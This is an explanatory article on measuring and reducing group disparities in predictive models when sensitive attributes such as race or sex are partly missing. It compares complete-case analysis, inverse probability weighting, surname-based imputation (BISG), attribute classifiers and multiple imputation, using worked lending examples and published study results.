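# Handling Missing Sensitive Attributes in Fairness-Aware Learning: Complete Cases, Imputation and Multi-Task Methods

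## Why fair training needs group labels, and how they come to be missing

Fairness-aware learning aims to make predictive models treat groups of people more equally while keeping the models accurate. The groups are defined by a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which law or policy restricts discrimination. In lending, for example, a bank trains a model on past loans and uses it to decide on new applications. If the bank trains for accuracy alone (an unconstrained model), the approval rates of two groups may end up far apart, because nothing in the training limits the difference. Fairness-aware methods try to reduce such gaps, either during training or in a later adjustment. Most of these methods require the bank to know which group each person belongs to, but banks, employers and hospitals often know this for only some of the people in their data.

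### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject the simpler remedy of deleting the column for race or sex and training on the rest, because other features usually contain enough information to predict the deleted one. They call this remedy "fairness through unawareness". A feature that stands in for the group in this way is a proxy. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics*, give the zip code as an example. People of the same origin tend to live in the same neighbourhoods, so a model given addresses has a good deal of information about race. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds the name on a CV and browsing history. In browsing history, a combination of features reveals the group, even though no single column looks suspicious.

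A recent American case involved a variable of this kind. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest, a student loan company, had used a "Cohort Default Rate" in its underwriting model and that this led to disparate outcomes, harming Black and Hispanic applicants among others. *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains that the variable was an average rate of loan default tied to particular colleges. Earnest settled without a court ruling on the allegation. It agreed to drop the variable, according to the office's *AG Campbell announces $2.5 million settlement with student loan lender*.

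In the *FFB* benchmark, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained models without fairness constraints on inputs that they define as non-sensitive. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, the rate of positive predictions still differed by 16.67 percentage points between men and women and by 12.23 points between racial groups. On a census task about employment, however, the difference by gender was only 0.60 points. Han and colleagues could tell that the gender difference was large in one case and small in the other only because the data recorded everyone's gender.

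### Three ways to measure the gap

Take a lender with 10,000 applicants, 6,000 in group 1 and 4,000 in group 2. It approves 60% of group 1, which is 3,600 people, and 40% of group 2, which is 1,600. Write A for a person's group, Ŷ for the decision (1 for approval) and Y for the true outcome (1 if the person would repay). Three rates describe how the lender treats each group g:

- the approval rate, p(g) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 given A = g)
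- the true-positive rate, t(g) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1 and A = g)
- the false-positive rate, f(g) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0 and A = g)

The gaps are differences between these rates, ignoring sign:

- demographic parity gap = |p(1) − p(2)|
- equal opportunity gap = |t(1) − t(2)|
- equalized odds gap = the larger of |t(1) − t(2)| and |f(1) − f(2)|

The lender's demographic parity gap is 60 − 40 = 20 points. The other two gaps depend on who would repay. Suppose 4,000 people in group 1 would repay and the lender approves 3,200 of them (80%), while 2,000 people in group 2 would repay and it approves 1,300 of them (65%). The equal opportunity gap is then 80 − 65 = 15 points. The remaining approvals go to people who would default: 400 of 2,000 in group 1 (20%) and 300 of 2,000 in group 2 (15%), a difference of 5 points. The equalized odds gap is the larger of these two differences, 15 points.

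This definition uses the larger difference, as *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) does. Other work, such as *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), adds the two differences, which would give the same lender a score of 20. Published equalized odds figures are therefore comparable only when they use the same definition.

Researchers disagree about which gap to close. Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Parity can also rule out a perfect predictor. If our lender approved exactly the people who would repay, it would accept 67% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, leaving a parity gap of about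 17 points, while the other two gaps would be zero. Equal opportunity, however, uses the recorded outcome as the truth, so any past discrimination that shaped that outcome also biases the measure.

### How a fairness term works

The most direct way to shrink a gap is to put it into the quantity that training minimises:

prediction loss + λ × gap

The prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts the outcome. The second part is the fairness term, and the developer sets its weight, λ (lambda). Suppose one candidate model has a loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.20, and another has a loss of 0.53 and a gap of 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.520 and 0.535, so training selects the first model. With λ at 0.5, they are 0.600 and 0.555, so it selects the second. With λ at zero, the fairness term drops out and training produces the unconstrained model. One way to choose λ is to retrain over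 a grid of values and keep the smallest one that meets the fairness requirement. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) does this for its comparison models.

Training adjusts a model in small steps, but approval is a yes-or-no decision. A tiny adjustment usually changes nobody's decision, so the true gap in approval rates can't be used to work out which way to adjust the model. Developers therefore substitute a measure that changes smoothly as the model does. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) penalises the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, penalise differences in average scores and warn that shrinking such a penalty need not shrink the gap in actual decisions. Suppose a lender approves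 anyone who scores 0.5 or above. If 60% of group 1 score 0.6 and the rest 0.1, while everyone in group 2 scores 0.4, both groups average 0.4 and the penalty is zero, yet the lender approves 60% of group 1 and nobody in group 2.

### Where the label is needed

The fairness term compares groups during training, so it can use only recorded rows, those of people whose group is known. Unrecorded rows can still help the model predict repayment. *FairSplit* (2026) tested the effect of missing group labels by hiding them from a fairness method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Photographs with hidden labels counted only towards the prediction loss. The unconstrained model had a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points.

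| Share of group labels hidden | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21.8 |
| 30% | 28.0 |
| 50% | 36.7 |
| 70% | 46.5 |

When 70% of the labels were hidden, most of the benefit disappeared. Randomly shuffled labels gave no benefit, which is good evidence that the improvement came from the group information rather than a side effect of the method.

This is one method on one image task, and Tomar's results on American census data look milder. Tomar ran a simulated audit that compared several methods and recommended one, then hid group labels from training and adjustment. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases. Rerunning the audit with every label in place but a different random seed changed it in 53.8%, though a rerun also drew different rows, so this figure reflects more than the randomness of training. Tomar's results do not really conflict with the image result, since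 a recommendation can stay the same while the recommended model gets worse. When Tomar hid every label, though, the methods that depend on groups in training became the unconstrained model.

Checking the finished model requires group labels, even if training used none, because all three gaps are calculated from rates within groups. Smooth substitutes for these gaps are imperfect, so a low penalty in training cannot replace a check on the model's actual decisions. Tomar kept the true labels for this check throughout. An organisation with missing labels cannot do the same, so its estimate of the gap may be wrong as well as its model.

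Only some methods need the group label when a decision is made. Hardt and colleagues adjust a trained model's output without changing the model, for instance by approving group 1 above one score and group 2 above another. Such a rule cannot handle an applicant whose group is missing. Methods that add a fairness term use it only during training, and as Han and colleagues point out, they do not require the sensitive attribute to make predictions.

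### Why labels are missing

Some group labels are missing for legal reasons. European data protection law, for example, prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion or health by default. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) faced this restriction in *Co-designing for Compliance*, when they built a fairness monitor with a European job platform that has over 10 million candidates. They used only age and gender, which candidates could volunteer and which fall outside the specially protected categories, and accepted less coverage in exchange for legal certainty.

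Other labels are missing because people decline to give them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that job seekers may withhold their gender for fear of discrimination when they apply in a field dominated by the other sex. American mortgage applicants must provide demographic data if they apply in person or by phone but can opt out if they apply online, according to Fortune's *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans* (2024).

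Group labels are sometimes missing because nobody asked for them or because the record stopped partway. Fortune reports, for example, that firms that buy mortgages from the original lender don't have to track demographics. Kenfack and colleagues observe that many image collections also lack demographic information. To add it, a developer must pay people to label each picture or rely on a classifier's predictions.

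### Three missingness mechanisms

How much damage the blanks do depends on the missingness mechanism, the process that determines whose group goes unrecorded. Statisticians distinguish three.

Group labels are **missing completely at random** when everyone's label has the same chance of being blank. For example, a computer fault might wipe the group field from a random 30% of the lender's files. The recorded rows are then a smaller but representative sample of all the applicants. He et al. consider this kind of missingness nearly impossible when people volunteer the information.

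Group labels are **missing at random** when other recorded information fully explains which ones are blank. Despite the name, the blanks follow a pattern. Suppose online applicants often skip the question and branch applicants rarely do, but the two groups skip it equally often within each channel. The lender knows who applied online, so it can correct for the difference, for example by giving more weight to the online applicants who answered.

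Group labels are **missing not at random** when the chance of a blank depends on the group itself, even among people whose other recorded data are the same. Suppose 20% of group 1 leave the question blank and 50% of group 2 do, because they fear how the lender will use the answer. The lender then has 4,800 rows labeled group 1 and 2,000 labeled group 2, so group 2 appears to make up 29% of applicants when it actually makes up 40%.

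He and colleagues think the last mechanism quite likely in practice, and it is the hardest to deal with. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* that when a value is missing because of what it is, collecting any amount of data of the same kind will not recover its true distribution. The lender cannot confirm that it has this problem, because it would need the missing answers to do so.

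Experts have also made different guesses about who is less likely to report their race. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) suggests that non-white housing applicants may be less likely to do so because they fear discrimination. Researchers at the NCRC, an American fair-lending group, told Fortune that the old assumption was the reverse, that borrowers who gave no race were more likely to be white. They have since dropped that assumption and now leave those loans out when they calculate lending by race. Leaving them out still assumes that the borrowers who reported their race are representative of those who did not.

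### Missing features are a different problem

Much of the research on fairness and missing data concerns missing inputs, such as income or a test result, rather than missing group labels. Missing inputs harm the prediction itself, because the model lacks part of what it predicts from. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022), in *Fairness without Imputation*, found 6–7% more missing values for under-represented minority students than for white and Asian students in the parent questionnaire of an American school survey. Filling in these values can discard useful information, because whether someone left a question blank may help to predict the outcome. Feng and colleagues proved that this loss can lower the accuracy that any fair classifier achieves. When a group label is missing, the inputs are still complete and the model predicts as before, but the lender can't compare groups.

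Lenders also lack repayment outcomes for the applicants they refuse. Goel and colleagues study data that include only people who received loans. Our lender refused 4,800 of its 10,000 applicants and will never know whether they would have repaid, so it could not calculate its equal opportunity gap from its own records even if it knew everyone's group.

### The families of methods

Complete-case analysis drops the rows with no recorded group. Imputation fills in each missing group with a guess or with probabilities, often from an attribute classifier, a model that predicts group from the other features. Some methods then train a fair model on these guesses, or pseudo-labels, as if they were the recorded groups. Multi-task learning fits related predictors together. One version predicts outcome and group from a shared encoder, the part of a neural network that both predictions use. Another fits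 a separate model for each group but links the models, so that a small group can benefit from a large group's data. Other methods use group labels from a different task or dataset. A final family trains without any group labels and saves the few that exist for checking the result.

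## Using only the people whose group is recorded

Complete-case analysis, also called listwise deletion, is the default in most statistical software, according to *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression*. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) found similar behaviour in four common fairness toolkits, which either dropped the rows or columns with missing values or expected the user to have removed them already.

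In fair training, complete-case analysis takes two forms. A developer can delete every row with no recorded group and train on the rest, or keep every row for the prediction loss and calculate only the fairness term on rows with a recorded group. Deletion discards information about repayment that the second form keeps, and the deleted rows may be most of the data. In both cases, the developer has to assume that the people who gave their group are typical of everyone else in it.

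### What deletion costs when the gap stays right

Suppose 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 tell the lender their group, and approved and refused applicants within each group are equally likely to answer. The recorded rows then contain 3,000 people from group 1, 1,800 of them approved, and 800 people from group 2, 320 of them approved. The approval rates are still 60% and 40%, so the demographic parity gap is still 20 points.

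The complete cases can give the correct gap even though the group labels are missing not at random. The gap compares rates calculated within each group, and each rate stays correct as long as the people who answered are typical of their own group. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* gives the same rule for regression. If missingness depends on the exposure (here, the group) and not on the outcome (here, the decision), complete-case analysis estimates the relationship between exposure and outcome without bias, even when the data are missing not at random. For the equal opportunity gap, the same condition has to hold among the people who would repay.

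The estimate is less precise with fewer people. The standard error of a rate, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of people. The standard error of group 2's approval rate rises from about 0.8 percentage points with 4,000 people to 1.7 with 800. A 95% interval for the gap widens from roughly 18–22 points to 16–24.

Deleting rows also changes what the model learns. Only 3,800 of the 10,000 rows remain, and group 2's share falls from 40% to 21%. The prediction loss is an average over rows, so mistakes about group 2 count about half as much, and the model may predict repayment less well for that group. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping all the rows for the prediction loss, though the fairness term still depends on the 800 people in group 2 whose group is recorded.

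Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) lost precision this way in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, an evaluation of their own company's software. The software recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or pass the request to a human reviewer. Of their 7,166 cases, only 920 were left for the comparison by race, because they excluded cases whose clinical notes did not state it. The error rate was 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.8 to 3.7 percentage points. For sex, with 6,505 cases, it ran from −1.7 to 0.7. The race comparison had only a 51% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, so Selvaraj and colleagues called the result inconclusive. The interval also accounts only for chance error. If doctors tend to note race in cases that are unusually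 easy or hard for the software, the estimate could be further off than the interval indicates.

### When disclosure depends on the decision

Now suppose that half of group 1 answers, as before, but that in group 2, 60% of approved people answer and only 30% of refused people do. This could happen if the lender asks after making its decision, or if applicants with weak credit records expect a refusal and leave the question blank. The lender has labels for 960 approved and 720 refused people in group 2, an approval rate of 960/1,680, or 57%. Group 1's rate is still 60%, so the measured gap is about 3 points, although the true gap is still 20.

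More data of the same kind would make this figure look more precise without correcting it. The error also affects training, because if a model initially reproduces the lender's past decisions, a fairness term calculated on these rows has only a 3-point gap to remove. The term could reach zero while most of the real gap remained.

Goel and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a related situation, where past decisions had kept whole rows out of the training data. They applied several published fairness methods to such data. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, one method meant to equalise the rate of positive decisions left a difference of 2.3 points on the training data and 26.5 points on the test data.

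The odds ratio can be more robust to missing group records than the gap in approval rates. Suppose 60% of all approved applicants and 30% of all refused applicants answer, whichever group they belong to. The recorded approval rates become 75% and 57%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 17.9. The odds of approval rise from 1.5 to 3 in group 1 and from 0.67 to 1.33 in group 2, so the odds ratio stays at 2.25. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* states that when missingness depends on the outcome alone, logistic regression, which estimates odds ratios, remains unbiased, while linear regression generally does not. When missingness depends on both the outcome and the exposure, both are generally biased. In the example with the 3-point gap, the odds ratio falls to 1.13.

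With realistic patterns of missing race, such errors can be large, and the amount of missing data alone is not enough to predict their direction. In *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity in CDC COVID-19 Case-Level Surveillance*, Zhang, Rose and colleagues (2022) used 114,793 cases from Minnesota and Utah with recorded race and ethnicity to calculate each group's infection rate relative to white people. They then hid some of these labels to match the patterns of missing data in other states and recalculated the ratios from the remaining cases. With Iowa's pattern, which hid race or ethnicity for 26% of people, complete-case analysis understated the ratio for American Indians and Alaska Natives by a third. With Pennsylvania's, which hid it for 64%, the ratio for the same group was about twice its true value, while the ratio for Black people was 54% too low.

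Deleting people whose race is unrecorded distorts infection rates more easily than approval rates. Deleting a case removes it from the count of infections but not from the census population used as the denominator. A group whose members often leave race blank therefore appears to have a lower infection rate than it does, even if the people who answer are typical of the group. Approval rates avoid this problem because deleting an applicant also removes them from the denominator.

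### Inverse probability weighting

One possible repair is to let each recorded person stand in for similar people who did not answer. If 30% of a certain kind of applicant answered, each of those who did counts as 1/0.3, or 3.33 people. This is inverse probability weighting. Each recorded person gets the weight

w = 1 / Pr(recorded, given group and decision)

and a group's approval rate is the total weight of its approved people divided by the total weight of all its recorded people. A developer can use the same weights in training, by multiplying each row's contribution to the fairness term.

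In the example with the 3-point gap, weighting each recorded person by the inverse of their true response rate restores the 20-point gap. The 960 approved people in group 2 count as 960/0.6 = 1,600 and the 720 refused people count as 720/0.3 = 2,400, so the group's approval rate returns to 40%. Everyone recorded in group 1 gets a weight of 2, so that group's rate stays at 60%.

However, the lender cannot calculate those response rates, because it doesn't know how many of the 2,440 approved applicants who withheld their group belong to group 2. It can calculate only the response rate for each decision, which is 53% for approved applicants (2,760 of 5,200) and 40% for refused ones. Weights based on these rates give estimated approval rates of 53% and 50% for the two groups, so the estimated gap is still about 3 points. The table compares the three patterns of disclosure; the true gap is 20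 points in each.

| Disclosure depends on | Who gives their group | Gap in recorded rows (points) | Gap after weighting by decision alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 50% of group 1, 20% of group 2 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Decision | 60% of approved, 30% of refused | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Both | 50% of group 1; in group 2, 60% of approved and 30% of refused | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The lender cannot tell from its files which disclosure pattern it has. The records behind the bottom row could equally have come from a lender whose true gap was 2.9 points and whose applicants' disclosure depended only on the decision, in which case the weighted estimate would be correct. Weighting therefore needs an assumption that these records cannot confirm, commonly that the labels are missing at random given the decision and the other recorded features. Without such an assumption, the lender needs new information, such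 as follow-up survey answers from people who first left the question blank.

Another option is to report the range of values a fairness measure could take. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) proposes calculating the measure for every joint distribution that fits the available data. Suppose the lender in the bottom row also knew from another source that 6,000 of its applicants were in group 1 and 4,000 in group 2. Depending on how the approved and refused people with no label divide between the groups, group 1's approval rate could be anywhere from 47 points higher than group 2's to 50 points lower. This range is accurate but nearly useless, because more than half the labels are missing. It would narrow if fewer were missing or if the lender had other data that linked group to decisions.

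Performance in training is not a reliable basis for choosing a method either. *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data* compared deletion, imputation and weighting for estimating how accurate a model would be once in use. The model's accuracy averaged 77%. Nothing during training revealed the errors in these estimates, which reached about 10 percentage points for all three methods and 25 for deletion in one scenario.

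### How far off a complete-case estimate can be

Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, derived a limit on the error. They measured fairness by the accuracy parity gap, the difference between two groups' average prediction errors, though they explain that the approach extends to other measures, including equal opportunity. With high probability, the error in the estimated gap is at most the sum, over the two groups, of

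mismatch + sampling error

The mismatch is the total variation distance between the distribution of everyone in the group and that of the group's weighted complete cases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If we look only at decisions in the example with the 3-point gap, group 2's approval rate is 40% overall and 57.1% among people whose group is recorded, so its mismatch is 17.1 points. Group 1 has no mismatch, so the measured gap of 2.9 points differs from the true gap of 20 points by the same 17.1 points. With the true weights, the mismatch is zero and the estimate approaches the true gap as the data grow.

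The sampling error shrinks roughly as √(log n / n), where n is the number of complete cases in the group, so it depends mostly on the smaller group. It grows when the weights are very uneven, because a few people then determine much of the result. Zhang and Long also proved a lower bound, showing that even with the true weights, an error of order 1/√n remains with some probability.

In a test of the upper bound on simulated data, each group had 50,000 people, and 56% of one group and 44% of the other were complete cases. The true gap was about 13 points, and the bound placed it between 0 and 25. This range rules out an extreme disparity but doesn't show that the model is fair. With only 800 complete cases in a group, the bound would be several times looser.

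Zhang and Long also tried the weights on COMPAS, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They hid one feature and the outcome for some defendants, then compared the gap estimated from complete cases with the gap in a separate part of the data with nothing hidden. The table gives the average error, in points, over 100 repeats.

| How values went missing | No weights | True weights | Weights from logistic regression | Weights from a support vector machine |
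|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| At random | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 46.5 |
| Not at random | 5.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 9.6 |

About 1.2 points of error remain even when values go missing completely at random, so this much is probably sampling noise. When values were missing at random, weights from logistic regression removed most of the extra error, but the model had the correct form by design, which an analyst with real data could not count on. When values were missing not at random, estimated weights barely helped. Weights from a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, led to far more error than using no weights. On gene data from 649 patients in an Alzheimer's study, weights from a random forest nearly doubled the error when values were missing at random. Zhang and Long suggest that flexible models can produce poor weights because they learn from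 yes-or-no labels for whether each record was complete. A model can predict these labels well and still estimate the probability of completeness poorly, and a probability close to zero produces a very large weight.

Every defendant's gender was known in these tests. The bound compares complete cases with everyone in the same group, so the same reasoning applies when group labels are missing. But the weights are then harder to estimate, because a model that predicts who reported their group cannot use group as an input when it is unknown for everyone who didn't report it.

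### Keeping every row for the prediction loss

The *FairSplit* experiment on celebrity photographs tested the form of complete-case analysis that keeps every record. The model predicts whether a face is labelled "attractive", with gender as the sensitive attribute. *FairSplit* divides the network's internal representation of each photograph into a part used for prediction and a part meant to absorb information about gender. The terms that enforce this division used only the photographs with a gender label. The table shows the gaps alongside average precision, which measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones (100 is perfect). All figures are averages over five runs.

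| Gender labels missing | Demographic parity gap (points) | Share of the full improvement kept | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 100% | 80.4 |
| 10% | 21.8 | 90% | 81.0 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 72% | 81.4 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 47% | 83.3 |
| 70% | 46.5 | 18% | 84.4 |
| Unconstrained model | 52.8 | 0% | 84.5 |

Average precision rose as labels disappeared, until the model was close to the unconstrained one on both measures. The lost fairness is more likely due to the fairness terms losing weight relative to the prediction loss than to a scarcity of labels. The collection has about 200,000 photographs, so tens of thousands of labels remained even with 70% missing, which is plenty for estimating a difference between two groups. But one of the fairness terms is a sum over labelled photographs, so it shrinks as labels go missing, and the researchers left all the settings unchanged. If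 this explanation is right, a developer could recover some of the lost fairness by giving the fairness terms more weight, though precision would fall somewhat. The experiment did not test this.

Wrong labels widened the gap more than missing ones. With 10% of the labels flipped, the gap was 28.3 points, about the same as with 30% missing. With 30% flipped, it was 53.1 points, and the benefit was gone. A developer who fills in blanks with poor guesses could therefore do worse than one who leaves them empty.

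The labels in this test went missing at random and in equal proportion for men and women, which is the most favorable case for complete-case training. The photographs with recorded labels were still representative of each group, unlike the lender's rows when disclosure depends on the decision. Other experiments have found that fair training on recorded rows alone can produce a less fair model than unconstrained training.

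### Studies of deletion in which everyone's group is known

Some research appears to support deletion but is easy to misapply. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, compared deletion with three simple ways of filling in missing values: using the most common value, predicting the value by regression, and copying from similar people. They set the share of missing values at 50% in three standard datasets, trained four types of model and tested each on complete data. Deletion most often gave the smallest gaps between groups, while using the most common value or copying from similar people gave the largest.

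However, Bhatti and colleagues hid only input values: checking account status and credit history in a German credit dataset, capital gains in Adult, and age and a risk category in COMPAS. They assumed that the sensitive attribute was always known. Their models had no fairness term, so the study doesn't show whether such a term works when it covers only some people. It does suggest that crude guesses about important inputs can widen the gaps in an ordinary model, perhaps because the model then relies more on other features that are proxies for group.

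Bhatti and colleagues also concluded that the missingness mechanism had no significant effect on fairness, which they thought might reassure practitioners who cannot identify the mechanism in their own data. Their results don't fully support this conclusion. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the demographic parity gap did vary significantly with the mechanism, and the mechanism's effect depended on how they handled the missing values. The German dataset has only 1,000 people, so a real effect there could easily have gone undetected.

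Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that values were missing completely at random in Adult, the Titanic passenger list and a recidivism dataset. They also found that the rows with missing values usually had smaller gaps between groups than the complete rows, and concluded that researchers were deleting some of the fairest data they had. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that these gaps may be small because people with incomplete records have fewer good outcomes whichever group they belong to. For example, if only 5% of one group and 3% of another earn a high income, the gap is just 2 percentage points, even though the first group's rate is two-thirds higher.

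In both studies, the researchers knew everyone's group, so they could compare the rows they deleted with the rows they kept. To get complete data to test against, Bhatti and colleagues had themselves first deleted the 3,620 of Adult's 48,842 records that had blanks. A lender with missing group labels has no such complete data for its own applicants.

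## Inferring the missing group, and the error this puts into measured disparities

A lender that is missing applicants' group labels can infer them from other information, such as surname, address or age. It can then compare approval rates between the inferred groups without dropping anyone. But some inferred labels will be wrong, and these errors can shrink, enlarge or reverse the measured gap. The effect depends on which applicants are mislabeled as well as how many.

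### Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding

The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data to estimate the probability that a person with a given surname and address belongs to each racial group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) recount in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. Lenders generally may not collect borrowers' race for such loans, so the bureau had to infer it.

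McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, set out the calculation, which applies Bayes' rule. For each group, BISG multiplies three numbers:

Pr(group) × Pr(surname given group) × Pr(place given group)

It then divides each product by the sum of the products for all groups, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose group 2 makes up 40% of the population and group 1 the other 60%, and a certain surname belongs to 3 in 1,000 members of group 2 and 1 in 1,000 members of group 1. Multiplying each group's population share by its surname rate gives 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012 for group 2 and 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for group 1. Knowing that a person has this surname therefore raises the probability that they belong to group 2 from 40% to 67%. If the person also lives in a district that is home to 4 in 10,000 members of group 2 and 2 in 10,000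 of group 1, the odds double from 2:1 to 4:1, and the probability rises to 80%.

These probabilities are correct only if the census tables describe the people the lender is studying. Loan applicants are not a random sample of the country, so McCartan and colleagues recommend replacing the national group shares with those of the study population where analysts know them. BISG also assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same group. This assumption is less accurate for the census category "Asian", which combines people of Indian, Chinese, Filipino and other origins who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. Even so, researchers have generally found BISG probabilities to be well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the people given an 80% probability belong to the group.

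*ℓBISG* (2026) is a variant that needs less information about names because it replaces the census table of surname frequencies with a list of names for each group. It performed as well as standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, where voters had reported their own race. Its developers also used it to predict religious sect in Lebanon.

### Attribute classifiers and nearest neighbours

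An organisation that has recorded the sensitive attribute for some people can use their data to train its own classifier to predict it for the rest. Logistic regression and random forests are common choices. A nearest-neighbour method takes a person whose group is missing, finds the people with a recorded group whose other features are most similar, and assigns the group that most of them belong to.

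Li, Mosaddegh and colleagues (2026), in *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study*, compared these methods on the health records of children treated for staphylococcus infections in Atlanta. Of the 5,309 children, 3.7% had no recorded race and 30.3% had no recorded ethnicity. The methods used each child's age, sex and insurance, along with characteristics of the surrounding census tract. Li and colleagues hid the labels of 554 children and counted how many each method got right.

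| Method | Race correct | Ethnicity correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbours | 83.9% | 91.2% |
| Logistic regression | 83.8% | 90.1% |
| Random forest | 79.8% | 90.4% |
| Multiple imputation (a single draw) | 73.6% | 86.6% |

The overall figures are high, but the results for small groups are very poor. The methods identified only 16–33% of the Hispanic children and at most 10% of the children whose race was neither Black nor White. The published rates imply that about one in ten of the test children was Hispanic, so labelling every child non-Hispanic would also have been right about 90% of the time.

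Results could be even worse for the children who needed imputation, because the test included only children with a recorded ethnicity. Children without one lived in tracts where 57% of residents were Black on average, compared with 35% for the others.

More detailed records do not necessarily solve the problem. In *RIDDLE*, Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018) trained a neural network on about 15,000 features, mostly diagnoses and medical procedures, from over 1.5 million patients in Chicago and New York. The network assigned 66.8% of patients to the correct one of four groups, compared with 64.4% for logistic regression and 53.2% for assigning everyone to the largest group.

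### Multiple imputation

Filling in each blank with the likeliest group treats a guess as a fact. Multiple imputation keeps the uncertainty by filling in the data several times:

1. The analyst fits a model that predicts group from the other recorded information.
2. For each unrecorded person, the analyst draws a group at random according to the predicted probabilities, and repeats this to create several completed datasets.
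3. The analyst calculates the gap separately in each dataset.
4. The average of these gaps is the final estimate.

The uncertainty of the final estimate comes from a formula known as Rubin's rules:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

Here m is the number of datasets, W is the average squared standard error within a dataset, and B is the variance of the estimates between datasets. Suppose five datasets give gaps of 18, 21, 20, 23 and 18 points, each with a standard error of 1 point. The average gap is 20, W is 1 and B is 4.5, so the total variance is 1 + 1.2 × 4.5 = 6.4. The standard error is therefore about 2.5 points, compared with the 1 point an analyst would have reported after filling in the data only once.

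Random draws are less accurate than best guesses by design. If someone has an 80% probability of belonging to group 2, the best guess is right 80% of the time, but a draw is right only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). This probably explains much of multiple imputation's low score in Atlanta. However, draws preserve the size of small groups. Among 100 children who each have a 20% probability of being Hispanic, best guesses label none as Hispanic, while draws label about 20.

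In their COVID-19 study, Zhang and colleagues created ten completed datasets, using age, sex and 18 characteristics of each person's county as predictors. With Iowa's pattern of missing data, multiple imputation cut the error in the infection ratio for American Indians and Alaska Natives from a third with complete cases to 4%. With Pennsylvania's pattern, where far more labels were missing, it reduced the error for every group except people of multiple or other races. This was a favourable test, because the imputation model included all the variables that determined whose label was hidden. Even then, with Iowa's pattern, one version of the model produced 95% intervals for the multiple-or-other category that missed the true ratio in all 100 repeats.

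### How random errors shrink a gap

Now suppose the lender infers every applicant's group with a proxy that is right for 80% of the people in each group, and its errors are unrelated to the decision. The proxy labels 5,600 people as group 1, of whom 4,800 belong to group 1 and 800 to group 2. The lender approved 60% of the 4,800 and 40% of the 800, or 3,200 people, so the approval rate for this label is 57.1%. The proxy labels the other 4,400 people as group 2, of whom 3,200 belong to group 2 and 1,200 to group 1. The lender approved 2,000 of these 4,400, or 45.5%. The measured gap is 11.7 points, although the true gap is 20.

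The gap shrinks because each label covers a mixture of the two groups. Let c(1) be the share of people labelled group 1 who really belong to it, and c(2) the same share for group 2. The two measured rates are

- for label 1: c(1) × p(1) + (1 − c(1)) × p(2)
- for label 2: c(2) × p(2) + (1 − c(2)) × p(1)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (c(1) + c(2) − 1) × true gap

In the example, c(1) is 4,800/5,600 = 0.857 and c(2) is 3,200/4,400 = 0.727. The shrinkage factor is 0.857 + 0.727 − 1 = 0.584, and 0.584 × 20 gives the measured 11.7 points.

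The shrinkage factor depends on group sizes as well as the proxy's accuracy, so a proxy can hide most of a disparity that affects a small minority. If group 2 made up only 10% of the 10,000 applicants, the same proxy would label 2,600 people as group 2, but only 800 of them would belong to it. The factor would fall to 0.28, and a 20-point gap would appear as 5.6 points.

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, derived an equivalent factor for the equal opportunity gap, using shares calculated only among people whose true outcome is positive. Their derivation also requires the proxy's errors to be unrelated to the decision among people in the same group with the same true outcome.

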